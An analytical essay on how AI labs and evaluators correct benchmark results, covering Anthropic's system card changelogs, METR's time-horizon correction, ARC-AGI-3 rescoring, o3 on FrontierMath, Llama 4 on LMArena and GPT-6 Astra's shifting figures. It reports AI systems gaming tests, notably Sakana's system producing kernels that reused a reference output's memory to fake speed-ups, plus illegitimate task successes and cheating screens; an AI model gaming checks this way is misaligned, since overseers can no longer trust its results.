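Anthropic's system cards have some of the most detailed correction records in the field, though the records vary a good deal in quality. The entries cover changes to results, to formatting, and to descriptions of how a test worked or what commitments a document contained. The table sorts the entries from three cards.

| Card | Changed results | Changed descriptions | Formatting and wording |
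|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | "Impossible Tasks" figures | New footnote | Punctuation |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | MMMU-Pro, 70.7% to 70.6%; Humanity's Last Exam with tools, 53.1% to 53.0%; two BrowseComp scores | "OSWorld" to "OSWorld-Verified"; reworded commitment; links to a risk report | "Model card" to "system card"; capital letters in footnotes |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | None | "A 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget" | None |

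The entry for Humanity's Last Exam is a good short correction. Anthropic gives both scores and explains that a better screen for cheating flagged three more answers. Three questions out of 2,500 are worth 0.12 points, which fits the drop from 53.1% to 53.0%. The entry for MMMU-Pro, a test of questions about images, gives both scores but no cause, so a reader can't tell whether the change fixed a typo or came from re-marking an answer. This hardly matters for a change of a tenth of a point, but Anthropic could have given the cause in two words.

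Correcting a description can matter more than correcting a score. Six days after publishing the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic corrected the token limit in a section on multi-agent systems, without changing any scores. But a token limit can affect results substantially, as it did for Sonnet 4.6 on BrowseComp. An outsider who tried to reproduce the Opus 4.8 results with the limit in the original card could have scored well below them and blamed Anthropic for inflating them.

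The change from "OSWorld" to "OSWorld-Verified" matters because the second is a revised version of the first, and readers need the right name to know which other scores they can fairly compare. Another change affected a commitment to write risk reports. The Opus 4.6 card had said the commitment covered "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5. Anthropic narrowed this to "all future frontier models" to match what it had originally written in the Opus 4.5 card. The changelog includes both versions, so anyone can compare them with the earlier card and decide whether the change was fair.

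Some entries are too vague to classify. A day after publishing the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic corrected "two model name typos" in it without giving the names or saying where they appeared. Readers can't tell whether the names were just misspelled, which would be harmless, or whether a score was credited to the wrong model. Removing the misattributed quotation from the same card was reasonable, but relabelling it with the right model's name would have kept the evidence in the card.

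A complete changelog lets anyone comparing two copies account for every difference and spot any unlisted change. Leaving out trivial entries could make important ones easier to find, though. The Opus 4.6 changelog runs from oldest to newest, so readers go through capitalization changes in footnotes before reaching the BrowseComp scores at the bottom. Putting changed results first, under their own heading, would solve this while keeping the list complete.

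### Four weeks with two sets of figures

The correction to the Claude 4 system card is the weakest of these. In May 2025, Anthropic published wrong figures for Claude Code Impossible Tasks, a test of whether a model cheats when given a coding problem with no honest solution. The right figures first appeared on August 5 in Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025), a supplement for its next model, Claude Opus 4.1, but Anthropic didn't fix the original card until September 2.

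For exactly four weeks, two of the company's documents gave different figures for the same test. The calculation can't have caused the delay, because Anthropic had already published the results. Someone probably had to update the original card separately, and nobody did. Anthropic deserves some credit for recording the August date in the changelog, since few readers would have worked out the delay without it. But the entry gives neither the old figures nor the new ones and refers the reader to a footnote.

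This mistake is easy to repeat because developers nearly always show a new model's results beside those of older models. Before publishing such a comparison, an evaluator can check each reused figure against its last published value. If the two differ, the older document needs a notice the same day.

### Old copies and silent edits

A correction doesn't reach copies already in circulation. The Opus 4.6 card exists at two addresses on Anthropic's servers, and both copies are dated "February 2026" on the cover. The changelog in one copy stops at February 10. That copy still has the old scores for Humanity's Last Exam and BrowseComp, but a reader may reasonably assume its changelog is complete. The original Claude 4 card is also still online and has no changelog.

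Old copies should stay available, because outsiders need them to check that a changelog is complete and links in other people's work depend on them. Each copy should have a version number and date on its cover, along with a link to a page that always lists the latest version, so that readers can see in a few seconds whether their copy is current.

Old copies are also the main protection against silent edits, in which an evaluator changes a published result without telling anyone. After a silent edit, two people can cite the same source and give different figures for the same result. Readers who discover the edit have reason to doubt all of the evaluator's other figures, so silently fixing a trivial error can do more harm than the error itself.

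Outside trackers look for such changes automatically. A typical tracker saves a copy of a document at intervals and computes a fingerprint of each copy, a string of characters that changes if even one letter of the file does. If two fingerprints differ, the tracker has to compare the text of the copies to find what changed.

ConductAtlas' *Anthropic — Claude Sonnet 5 System Card* (2026) shows how noisy that comparison can be. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' policies, counted 251 modified sentences in the card, plus one added sentence and one removed. Anthropic had added a changelog for an update dated July 10, and many of the other changes were to spacing, punctuation and page breaks. Inserting the changelog may have caused some of these by shifting the text. ConductAtlas compared copies from July 8 and July 14, which is consistent with the changelog's date, and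 reported in its summary no apparent change to the card's safety findings.

A reader could still miss a changed score among 251 harmless differences. To check for this, the reader can use a short program to compare only the numbers in the two copies. An evaluator could make that program unnecessary by publishing its results as a data file alongside the document, because comparing two versions of the file would show only the changed scores.

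### A new leader on ARC-AGI-3

Changes of method need a notice even when nobody made a mistake. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules a model has to work out for itself. According to Particle.news' *ARC-AGI-3 Launch Exposes Sharp Gap Between Humans and Top AI Models*, Gemini 3.1 Pro led at the release in March 2026 with 0.37%, ahead of GPT-5.4 with 0.26% and Claude Opus 4.6 with 0.25%. In the April 20 version of the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%.

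The likely reason is a new scoring method. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026), a document for programmers, records the change on April 14, six days before the date on the revised paper. The benchmark scores a model partly on how few actions it needs compared with people. The comparison was originally with the second-best person on each level and is now with the median person. ARC Prize also raised the maximum score on a level from 1.0 to 1.15 times the human baseline.

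Neither change can lower a score, because the median person never needs fewer actions than the second-best, but both can change how models rank. Suppose a model takes 60 actions on a level where the second-best person took 20 and the median person took 30. If efficiency were a simple ratio (the real formula is more complicated), the model's would rise from 33% to 50%. If it also took 60 actions on a level where the two people took 20 and 21, its efficiency there would rise only from 33% to 35%. A model gains most if its few successes come on levels where people's action counts differed widely. Opus 4.6's score doubled, while Gemini's rose by at most about a third if it stayed in second place.

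This explanation fits the timing and the direction, but it is an inference. ARC Prize also updated several of the games on April 14, and new runs of the models could have changed the scores too.

By the definitions used here, this is a re-estimate, since comparing models with the second-best person was a legitimate choice. The paper's main finding, that people can solve all the games and every model tested scored under 1%, still holds. But if someone wrote in March that Google's model was ahead, that claim now conflicts with the current paper, and both sets of scores have the same benchmark name and month. ARC Prize could have prevented the confusion with a line under the score table, such as "Scores use the median human baseline adopted on April 14. Under the March baseline, Opus 4.6 scored 0.25%."

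### Warning before the new figure is ready

Sometimes an evaluator knows that a result is wrong long before it knows the correct result. Epoch AI was in this position with FrontierMath in May 2026 and warned readers a month before it could publish new scores.

An evaluator has good reason to spend a few days confirming that an error exists before announcing it. A false alarm may lead people to throw out a sound result, and it will make it harder to get attention for the next warning. A vague warning also gives anyone who dislikes a result an excuse to ignore it. But these risks don't justify silence while the evaluator works out the error's exact size, because people go on using the figure in the meantime.

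What to publish first depends on how long the repair takes. METR could recalculate every horizon from stored data, so it posted the corrected values at once and explained them 17 days later. That was better than leaving figures it knew to be wrong on the page until the explanation was ready. An evaluator that has to rewrite tasks or rerun models may need weeks, in which case it should publish a warning before the corrected values.

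Even without a new figure, an evaluator can often tell readers whether the old one is probably too high or too low. A warning can also cover results that share the fault. Anthropic corrected Opus 4.6's score on Humanity's Last Exam on February 17, after improving its screen for cheating, and corrected the BrowseComp scores 17 days later for the same kind of reason. Both tests let the model search the web. A note in February that the BrowseComp scores had yet to go through the new screen would have cost one sentence. (The card also reports results on a third search test, DeepSearchQA. Its changelog doesn't mention whether Anthropic rechecked those.)

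Evaluators sometimes publish a warning without a corrected figure. On May 8, the day it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR put a notice on its page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. METR hadn't found a mistake in those measurements, and a better figure would require a new task suite. Placing the notice on the chart made sense because people were likely to copy the figure from there.

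Temporary warnings need an end date, or at least a date when the evaluator will next report. ARC Prize labels some results on its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* "preview", meaning that they are unofficial and may rest on incomplete testing, and marks some cost estimates as provisional until it can retest a model. These labels appear beside the results, as they should, but the notes explaining them have no dates, so a visitor can't tell how long a retest has been pending or when to expect it.

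## Updating the forecasts and decisions that used the old figure

By the time an evaluator corrects a score, other people have usually copied it into news stories, leaderboards, combined indices, forecasts and safety reports, and some may have bought a product because of it. The evaluator can't edit their publications, but it can contact some of the people who used the score and help the rest work out what to change.

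### Who can be told

Organizations that take results straight from the evaluator, as Epoch AI does with METR's time horizons, are the easiest to reach. The evaluator usually knows who they are, and one message can fix a number that many people see. The evaluator can also write to the model's developer, journalists who covered the result, and researchers whose papers cite it.

Evaluators can't identify everyone who pasted a screenshot of the chart into a presentation, and they rarely learn which purchases relied on it. When Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro in its index of coding agents, Codex overtook Claude Code. A company that had already bought Claude Code because it was ahead had no particular reason to check the ranking again. The most an evaluator can do for such a buyer is state plainly, wherever the ranking appears, that the order has changed.

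Some copies of a figure update automatically. *The Task Horizon*, Poleg's personal dashboard, charts the values in METR's results file, so it picks up corrections without anyone contacting Poleg. But its notes don't mention the March correction, so someone who remembered 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 would find about 12 there and no explanation. An evaluator could prevent this by putting the date and reason for each change in the data file.

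### The old figure after the correction

AI Newspaper Today's *Claude Opus 4.6 Goes Exponential on METR Benchmark, Completing 14-Hour Human Tasks* still gave the model's horizon as 14.5 hours in early May, two months after METR had corrected the figure. The article probably dates from February, and news sites rarely update old stories. The article also said the model could do such tasks "reliably", which a 50% horizon doesn't show.

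Metavert's reference page, *METR Benchmarking*, handles the change much better. It lists 12.0 hours, notes that METR first reported about 14.5, and explains why the figure fell. But a list further down the page gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, a figure from METR's old task suite, and dates it to mid-2025, months before the model came out.

An incorrect explanation of an error can do more damage than an outdated figure. MindStudio's *Time Horizons Benchmark Numbers Are Understated by ~35%*, a May 2026 post from a company that sells tools for building AI agents, claims that the penalty in METR's code lowered recent horizons and that giving every model the same slope would raise them by about 35%. METR found that the penalty raised recent horizons and that a shared slope lowers them, cutting Opus 4.6's to about 8 hours 20 minutes. The 35% may come from METR's estimate of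 how far reasonable alternative curves reduce recent horizons.

The post assumes that a shallower curve always crosses 50% at a shorter task length, which is true only for weak models. A reader who trusted the post and added 35% to 12 hours would get 16.2 hours, nearly twice what a shared slope gives. The post draws on an interview with METR's David Rein and spells the organization's name "Meter", so the mistake may have come from someone summarizing a recording. It also doesn't mention that METR had already fixed the penalty. METR might have prevented some of this confusion by writing "the published horizons of recent models were too high" in its log entry.

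No one seems to have measured how often people keep using AI scores that have been corrected, but there is good evidence on retracted scientific papers. In *Continued use of retracted papers*, Hsiao and Schneider (2021) studied 7,813 retracted papers indexed in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. In open-access articles, they found 13,252 passages that cited one of these papers after its retraction. Only 722 (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction, and authors generally described the papers as they had before the retraction.

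Some of those authors had probably finished writing before the retraction appeared. A retraction is also more serious than most corrections, since a retracted paper may be worthless, while METR's old figures were roughly right. But retractions are much easier to notice, because journals mark the paper and databases flag it. Benchmark scores have no equivalent system, so people probably don't notice corrections to them any more often than they notice retractions.

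### Combined indices

An error in one benchmark also affects any index built from it. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from 59 benchmarks, including METR's time horizons and FrontierMath, into a single number for each of 264 models. One wrong score greatly affects the result for a model with only four scores, the minimum for inclusion, but has little effect for a model with thirty.

When Epoch AI learns that a benchmark has errors, it keeps the old scores but divides them by the highest score possible given the faulty problems. For FrontierMath version 1, that is 57% on Tiers 1–3 and 60% on Tier 4. When a model has scores on both versions, Epoch uses only the one from version 2. Rescaling is a sensible way to keep older models in the index when nobody can rerun them.

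The adjustment works for FrontierMath because its faults nearly always turned right answers into wrong ones. It would mislead on a benchmark with leaked answers. SWE-bench Verified is still in the index, and OpenAI's audit found that at least 16.4% of its problems were faulty. Dividing the best score at the time, 80.9%, by 0.836 would give 97%. But models had passed some of the faulty problems by remembering the original fix, so much of that increase would be undeserved. (Epoch gives FrontierMath as its example of rescaling and doesn't specify whether it adjusts SWE-bench Verified.)

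### From a corrected score to a new date

Many forecasts extend the trend in time horizons forward from the latest model. If the best horizon is *H* and it doubles every *D* months, it will reach a target *L* after *D* × log₂(*L*/*H*) months. Correcting the starting point from *H*<sub>old</sub> to *H*<sub>new</sub> delays that date by

$$D\log_2\frac{L}{H_{\text{new}}} - D\log_2\frac{L}{H_{\text{old}}} = D\log_2\frac{H_{\text{old}}}{H_{\text{new}}}$$

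The delay is the same for a one-week horizon as for a one-year horizon, because the target cancels out. For Opus 4.6, the delay is log₂(14.5/12), or 0.27 doublings. With a doubling time of four months, every date becomes about 33 days later. The delay is 24 days with the 89-day doubling time that METR estimated in January for the period since 2024, and 58 days with the long-run figure of seven months. People who expect slower progress therefore have to move their dates further.

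On January 14, the METR employee who writes for Planned Obsolescence gave a median guess of 24 hours for the best time horizon at the end of 2026, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. After Opus 4.6 came out, the forecaster decided that 24 hours was much too low and guessed over 100.

The January forecast still looks too low after the correction. Even if the horizon doubles only every seven months, it will grow from 12 hours in early February to 24 by September. The correction matters more for the new guess of 100 hours by the end of December. Starting from 14.5 hours, the horizon would have to double every 3.9 months to get there. Starting from 12 hours, it would have to double every 3.5 months. That is about the pace the forecaster gives for 2025 alone, which is the fastest recent pace, so the guess no longer leaves room for growth to slow.

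The choice of doubling time still matters far more than the correction. Starting from five hours in January, the forecaster projects in footnotes a horizon of 16.4 hours by the end of the year with the long-run trend, 43 hours with the trend since 2024, and 54 hours with the pace of 2025. The highest projection is more than three times the lowest, whereas the correction lowers a forecast by 17% if the doubling time stays the same. The post is also a good example of how to update a forecast, because it uses the corrected horizon in the text and gives both values and their dates in a footnote.

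### When the slope changes too

The calculation above assumes that the doubling time stays the same. But forecasters estimate the doubling time by fitting a line to the horizons, so an error in the horizons can change the line's slope and therefore the doubling time.

On a logarithmic scale, steady doubling is a straight line whose slope is the number of doublings per day. If a correction changes model *i*'s log₂ horizon by *δ<sub>i</sub>*, and the model came out on date *t<sub>i</sub>*, an ordinary least-squares slope changes by

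$$\frac{\sum_i (t_i-\bar t)\,\delta_i}{\sum_i (t_i-\bar t)^2}$$

where *t̄* is the average release date. If the correction lowers every horizon by the same percentage, the terms cancel and the slope doesn't change. If it lowers recent horizons most, the slope falls and the doubling time gets longer. METR's correction was of this second type. It cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 17%, while Metavert reports that METR's data file now has Opus 4.5 at about 4.9 hours, only 8% below the January figure.

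A line through just two models shows roughly how large the effect is. The first GPT-4, with a horizon of 3.5 minutes, came about 1,059 days before Opus 4.6. The horizon doubled every 133 days with the old figure for Opus 4.6, and every 138 days with the new one. The correction delays the forecast date for a 160-hour horizon, about a month of full-time work, by 36 days if the forecaster changes only the starting point, and by 55 days if they also use the slower growth rate.

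The effect is larger over short periods. Opus 4.6 came out about 75 days after Opus 4.5. The doubling time between them is 52 days using the old figures for both models and 58 days using the corrected ones. Combining the corrected figure for Opus 4.6 with the January figure for Opus 4.5 gives 64 days, which overstates the slowdown.

METR's January doubling times were 131 days since 2023 and 196.5 days overall. METR didn't restate them in its March account or in the text of its time horizons page, but its data file contains newer values. Metavert, which read the file on October 6, gives 129 days since 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158. Poleg gives the same figure for that period and about 188 days overall.

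Both are slightly shorter than in January, although the correction on its own should have made them longer. This is probably because the new fits include later models. Opus 4.6 and the early version of Claude Mythos Preview (about 17.4 hours) both improved on Opus 4.5 faster than the earlier trend. Running METR's public code on the same models with and without the old penalty would isolate the effect of the mistake.

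Neither Metavert nor Poleg gives an updated doubling time for the period since 2024, where the correction should matter most because the period is short and recent. Some forecasts depend on the growth rate in that period. For example, the forum post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* used METR's January release to argue that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It cited this as a sign that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) might be about three years away. The correction probably doesn't overturn that argument, but readers can't check without an updated doubling time.

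### Re-checking a safety decision

No developer seems to have said publicly whether a corrected evaluation changed one of its risk determinations. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports come closest. METR (2026) reviewed the February 11 and March 3 versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. It published both reviews, with an appendix on the differences, and promised to publish an update if the public version contained changes that materially affected its opinions.

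METR made the same commitment after reviewing Anthropic's case that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (METR, 2026) judged that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Neither review concerned a corrected score, but the same arrangement would suit one. A developer could commit in advance to reopening a determination whenever a result behind it changes materially.

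Rechecking a decision needn't take long. Suppose a developer has promised stronger security for any model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours (an invented threshold). At the old figure of 14.5 hours, Opus 4.6 is 1.5 doublings below the threshold, which is just under six months of progress if horizons double every four months. At the corrected figure of 12 hours, it is 1.7 doublings below, or just under seven months. Opus 4.6 doesn't require the stronger security under either figure, but the developer has about one more month to prepare.

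However, the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 extends to about 61 hours, well above the threshold. A developer that relied on the 12-hour estimate alone would have a weak case with or without the correction, because a determination that a 17% change could reverse was already too fragile.

A finding that a model is below a threshold needs rechecking if the score behind it was too low, whereas correcting a score that was too high can only strengthen the finding. Most repairs to faulty tasks raise scores, as they did for FrontierMath and CORE-Bench. A correction can also move two measures in opposite directions. METR's correction lowered the 50% horizons of strong models but generally raised 80% horizons, which are more relevant to risks that require a model to work reliably without supervision. The choice of measure can change which model ranks higher. In the figures that Metavert copied from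 METR, Opus 4.6 has a longer 50% horizon than Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% horizon (about 70 minutes, compared with about 90).

Developers usually have other evidence, which may be enough to support a determination without the corrected score, but it has to be independent. A developer that checked METR's horizon against the Epoch Capabilities Index would be counting some of the same evidence twice, because the index includes METR's horizons. The check should also cover other known problems with the test. Metavert cites a METR report from May in which reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate. If a developer still counts such runs as passes, its figure is too high for a second reason.

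The developer can publish the outcome in the changelog entry for the corrected score. In the invented case, it could write: "The 50% horizon is 12 hours, down from 14.5. Our threshold is 40 hours, so the determination is unchanged, but we rechecked the 80% horizon because the correction raised it." Without such a note, outsiders can't tell whether the developer reviewed the decision.

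## When outsiders contradict a laboratory's figure

A developer can usually choose when to re-examine one of its own results, but it loses that choice once an outsider publishes a different figure for the same model. Both figures can be right if the tests ran under different conditions, though readers tend to assume that one is wrong. Developers often reply that the conditions did differ. Sometimes that fully explains the gap, but in other cases it hides a mistake, or the developer's figure is accurate but describes a model that nobody outside the company can use.

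### Matching the conditions

The conditions that differ most often are the version of the model, the computing power allowed per task, the scaffold, the set of tasks, and the number of attempts. To find out which one matters, an outsider can start from the developer's settings and change one at a time. If the outsider can reproduce the published figure with the developer's settings, it isn't an error, even if the model does badly under other settings. CAIS's rerun of SWE-Bench Pro supported OpenAI's scores in this way.

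The number of attempts is easy to overlook. Suppose a developer counts a task as solved if any of *k* attempts succeeds. If the model's chance of solving task *i* in one attempt is *p<sub>i</sub>*, its expected score over *N* tasks is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

A model with a 10% chance of solving each task scores 10% with one attempt per task and 57% with eight. A model that always solves the same tenth of the tasks and never solves the rest scores 10% either way. An outsider therefore can't convert one figure into the other without results for each task.

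The set of tasks being scored can change unintentionally. In April 2025 the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's reasoning model o3 on ARC-AGI-1, an earlier puzzle benchmark in the same series as ARC-AGI-3. At the highest setting, o3 returned answers to only 37 of 100 tasks and got 82% of them right. Counting the missing answers as failures would give about 30%. ARC Prize warned against using the 82% figure because the tasks that finished first were easier (*Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI*, 2025), and it kept the run off its leaderboard.

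Outsiders often can't get the developer's settings. In that case, they can fairly conclude only that the published figure doesn't match how the available model performs. Showing that the developer made a mistake takes more evidence.

### o3 on FrontierMath

OpenAI announced o3 on December 20, 2024, with a score of 25.2% on FrontierMath. No earlier model had solved more than 2% of the problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Nobody outside OpenAI could check the score until the company released o3 on April 16, 2025. Two days later, Epoch AI published its own result, which was about 10% according to Crouse (2025) in *OpenAI's o3*.

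Epoch AI did not take part in OpenAI's test, so it could only list possible reasons for the gap between their results. OpenAI might have used a better scaffold or more computing power. It might also have used the 180 problems that existed in November 2024, whereas Epoch used a later set of 290.

The choice of problems can't explain everything. A score of 25% on the smaller set is 45 problems. If the larger set contains the smaller one, those 45 would be over 15% of the 290, even if o3 had failed every problem that Epoch added. (A score of 25.2% isn't a whole number of problems out of 180, so OpenAI's figure may be an average over several runs, or may come from a slightly different set.)

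ARC Prize's results suggest that the model and the computing power mattered more. The foundation had tested the December version, which also scored much higher than the model OpenAI released.

| Test | December 2024 version | Released version |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 25.2% (OpenAI) | about 10% (Epoch AI) |
| ARC-AGI-1, low setting | 76% | 41% |
| ARC-AGI-1, higher setting | 88% (high) | 53% (medium) |

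At its medium setting, the released o3 returned no answer for seven of the 100 problems. Even if it had solved all seven, it would have scored 60%, well below 76%.

OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released version is a different model from the December version and offers less computing power. It also disclosed that the December version had been trained on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, while the released version was not directly trained on it. Because the versions differed in all three ways, nobody can tell from these scores how much each difference contributed.

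The smaller o3-mini had already produced a similar gap on FrontierMath. OpenAI reported 32% when the model could run Python code, and Epoch measured 11%. Epoch's lead mathematician read the transcripts from OpenAI's high-scoring run and found them extremely long, with the model often catching its own mistakes. This supports the idea that OpenAI's extra computing power contributed to the higher score.

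This shows that people who bought access to o3 in April didn't get the model that had scored 25.2%, but not that the score was wrong. Under Epoch's conditions, the best OpenAI model, o4-mini, reached only 15 to 19%. OpenAI conceded that the models differed, but not that the December score was an error. It could have prevented much of the confusion by giving them different names, as ARC Prize does by listing the December model as "o3-preview".

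### Llama 4 on LMArena

The leaderboard LMArena, now called Arena, ranks models by visitors' votes instead of scoring them against an answer key. A visitor enters a prompt, reads replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings much like those in chess. A model rated 50 points above another should win about 57% of their contests.

Meta released its Llama 4 models on April 5, 2025. Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, reproduced an announcement in which the head of Meta's generative AI group praised the performance of one of them, Maverick, for its cost. He cited a rating of 1417 for an "experimental chat version". Meta hadn't released that version, so he had paired the price of one model with the rating of another.

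Users soon noticed that Maverick behaved very differently on LMArena than elsewhere, even with the instructions Meta recommended. *Llama 4*, a post in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, attributed the difference to Meta's use of an "experimental chat version" on LMArena and called the results fake. That is a little too strong, since the votes were real and the announcement did name the version. But few readers would have realized that they couldn't download the model rated 1417.

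LMArena responded by April 8. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), it said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model to appeal to human voters. LMArena released more than 2,000 of the contests, promised to add the public version to the leaderboard, and announced a change to its rules. The contests showed that the experimental model appealed to voters with consistently longer and more heavily formatted answers and frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). When LMArena ranked the unmodified version, it came below rivals that were months old, according to Neowin's *Llama 4 maverick*.

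Meta conceded much less. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that the company described the model as one of many versions it was experimenting with. Meta also denied artificially boosting its scores. Forlini's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (2026) recounts that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results. His former position makes the admission strong evidence, but the word "fudged" doesn't establish which results he meant or what Meta did to them.

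Whether Meta broke a rule is less clear. heise online points out that LMArena didn't specifically forbid testing customized models. But LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, an earlier version of the site's rules, allowed only generally available models on the public leaderboard. So a company could test an unreleased model without breaking the rules, and LMArena could still be wrong to list it on the leaderboard.

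Under its current policy, last updated on April 30, Arena (2026) requires developers to confirm in writing that a model tested before release is identical to the one they intend to release. The public must be able to use the model within two weeks of the score's publication. If either condition fails, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. The written confirmation is useful because developers can no longer claim to have misread the policy. However, Arena still has to notice any difference between the two versions, and one less obvious than the use of emoticons could be hard to spot.

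A rating can be too high even when the released model is identical to the one tested. If a developer tests several versions privately and releases the one with the highest rating, that rating will be too high on average because it reflects luck as well as quality. For example, if ten versions are equally good and each rating has a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 15 points too high on average. That is the difference between winning 50% and 52% of contests, which is small but could decide who leads a close ranking.

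In *Our response*, Arena rejected claims that it gave large companies preferential treatment in testing before release. It replied that any developer can submit as many versions as capacity allows, and that it had helped Cohere, a smaller company, test nine since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. This reasonably answers the complaint about fairness, but the ratings are still biased for every developer that tests several versions and keeps the best. Collecting new votes on the released version would remove that bias.

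### Sakana AI's speed-ups

In February 2025 the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that uses language models to write kernels, the small programs that do the calculations on graphics chips. Sakana claimed that its kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than the standard ones in PyTorch, a widely used software library. It also published the code, and within about a day programmers on X had run some of the kernels and found that the speed-ups weren't real.

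The flaw was in the test, which ran the standard kernel and the new one and compared their outputs. The standard kernel's answer could still be in the chip's memory when the new kernel started, and the new kernel could use the same memory for its output. A kernel that skipped most of the work could therefore return the right answer very quickly. Sakana admitted almost at once that its system had found a way to cheat, tightened the test, and said it would revise its paper.

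This result would have been wrong under any test conditions, because the kernels weren't doing the calculation. A rough estimate can sometimes reveal such an error before anyone reads the code. A chip that moves three terabytes of data a second needs at least a millisecond to read three gigabytes, so a measurement that shows a kernel processing that much new data in a tenth of a millisecond is wrong. Filling the output memory with random numbers before each run would also have exposed the flaw, since a kernel that wrote nothing would have returned those numbers.

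Sakana's openness made the correction fast because critics had everything they needed on the first day. It also made the company look worse that week than it would have if it had published only the headline figure. With o3, outsiders waited almost four months for a model they could test.

### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

Paul Erdős posed hundreds of mathematical problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a website that records which have been solved. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others.

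Bloom objected that this misrepresented what had happened. On his site, "open" means only that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found papers he had missed. Weil deleted his post within days, and his colleague Sébastien Bubeck, who had also promoted the results, acknowledged that the model had found existing solutions.

GPT-5's answers were real and only the description of them was wrong, so nobody needed to rerun the model to settle this. Finding an obscure paper that solves a problem under different terminology is useful, but it is a different skill from solving the problem. OpenAI could have avoided the mistake by asking Bloom what "open" meant before the announcement. Deleting the post was a poor way to correct the claim, because people who had already seen it got no notice.

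### The moving figures for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI published its announcement of GPT-6 Astra shortly after 2 p.m. on September 3, 2026, took it down, and republished it later that afternoon with different evaluation results. Forlini, a reporter at Fortune, compared copies saved by the Internet Archive and found that some figures changed again after it was republished.

| Result | 2:23 p.m., September 3 | About 5:20 p.m., September 3 | September 4 |
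|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate, GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Astra | 97.6% | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points from run to run, and that it had made fixes so the numbers were its best estimates. Run-to-run variation is a believable explanation for the FrontierMath changes. Every FrontierMath score in the table corresponds to a whole number of problems solved out of the 41 private ones. Fable 5.1, from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, went from 36 solved problems to 32 and then 34. The standard error on a score of 36 out of 41 is about five percentage points, so three runs of the same model could easily give these results.

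Run-to-run variation is a weaker explanation for the hallucination rates. A drop from 4.2% to 2% could easily be luck if the test had 200 questions, but probably not if it had 1,000. The other model's rate fell at the same time and rose again with Astra's, which suggests a change in how OpenAI ran or graded the test. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that the system card doesn't give the number of questions, so outsiders can't do this calculation.

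GPT-5.6 Sol's score on OpenAI's internal version of ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, had the same problem as o3's December score. It rose from 5.5% to 11.5%, and OpenAI explained that the higher score came from a level of reasoning that customers can't buy. OpenAI said it was considering whether to go back to 5.5%.

OpenAI's changes to its benchmark figures look more like the result of a rushed launch than a plan to mislead, because only some of them favoured Astra. Forlini's headline describes OpenAI as quietly boosting some of Astra's figures. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score did rise from 98.6% in a draft that OpenAI had sent to journalists to 99.99% in the live post, and its coding score rose from 57.7% to 57.9%. But OpenAI also raised the scores of two Anthropic models on a health benchmark by between one and two points, and the higher ExploitBench score made Astra's predecessor look better.

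OpenAI did not tell readers that the figures had changed. It answered Forlini's questions by the following evening, but the edits became known only because the Internet Archive had saved six copies of the page in three hours. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads evaluation research at the data company Snorkel AI, considers last-minute changes to scores normal, but he told Forlini that companies should report what has changed about a test whenever they revise a result. OpenAI could have done this in a line or two for each figure.

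### Who paid for FrontierMath

An outsider can contradict a developer's figure only with access to the model and the freedom to publish, and money can affect both. For example, OpenAI funded FrontierMath, the benchmark Epoch AI later used to contradict OpenAI's figure.

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024 without naming OpenAI. Its contract barred it from disclosing OpenAI's role without the company's permission. Epoch says it asked for permission before the announcement but got it only shortly before OpenAI presented o3. On December 20, the day of that presentation, Epoch acknowledged OpenAI's support in a footnote to the fifth update of its paper, but didn't mention that OpenAI had many of the answers. By then, readers had taken FrontierMath for an independent test for about six weeks.

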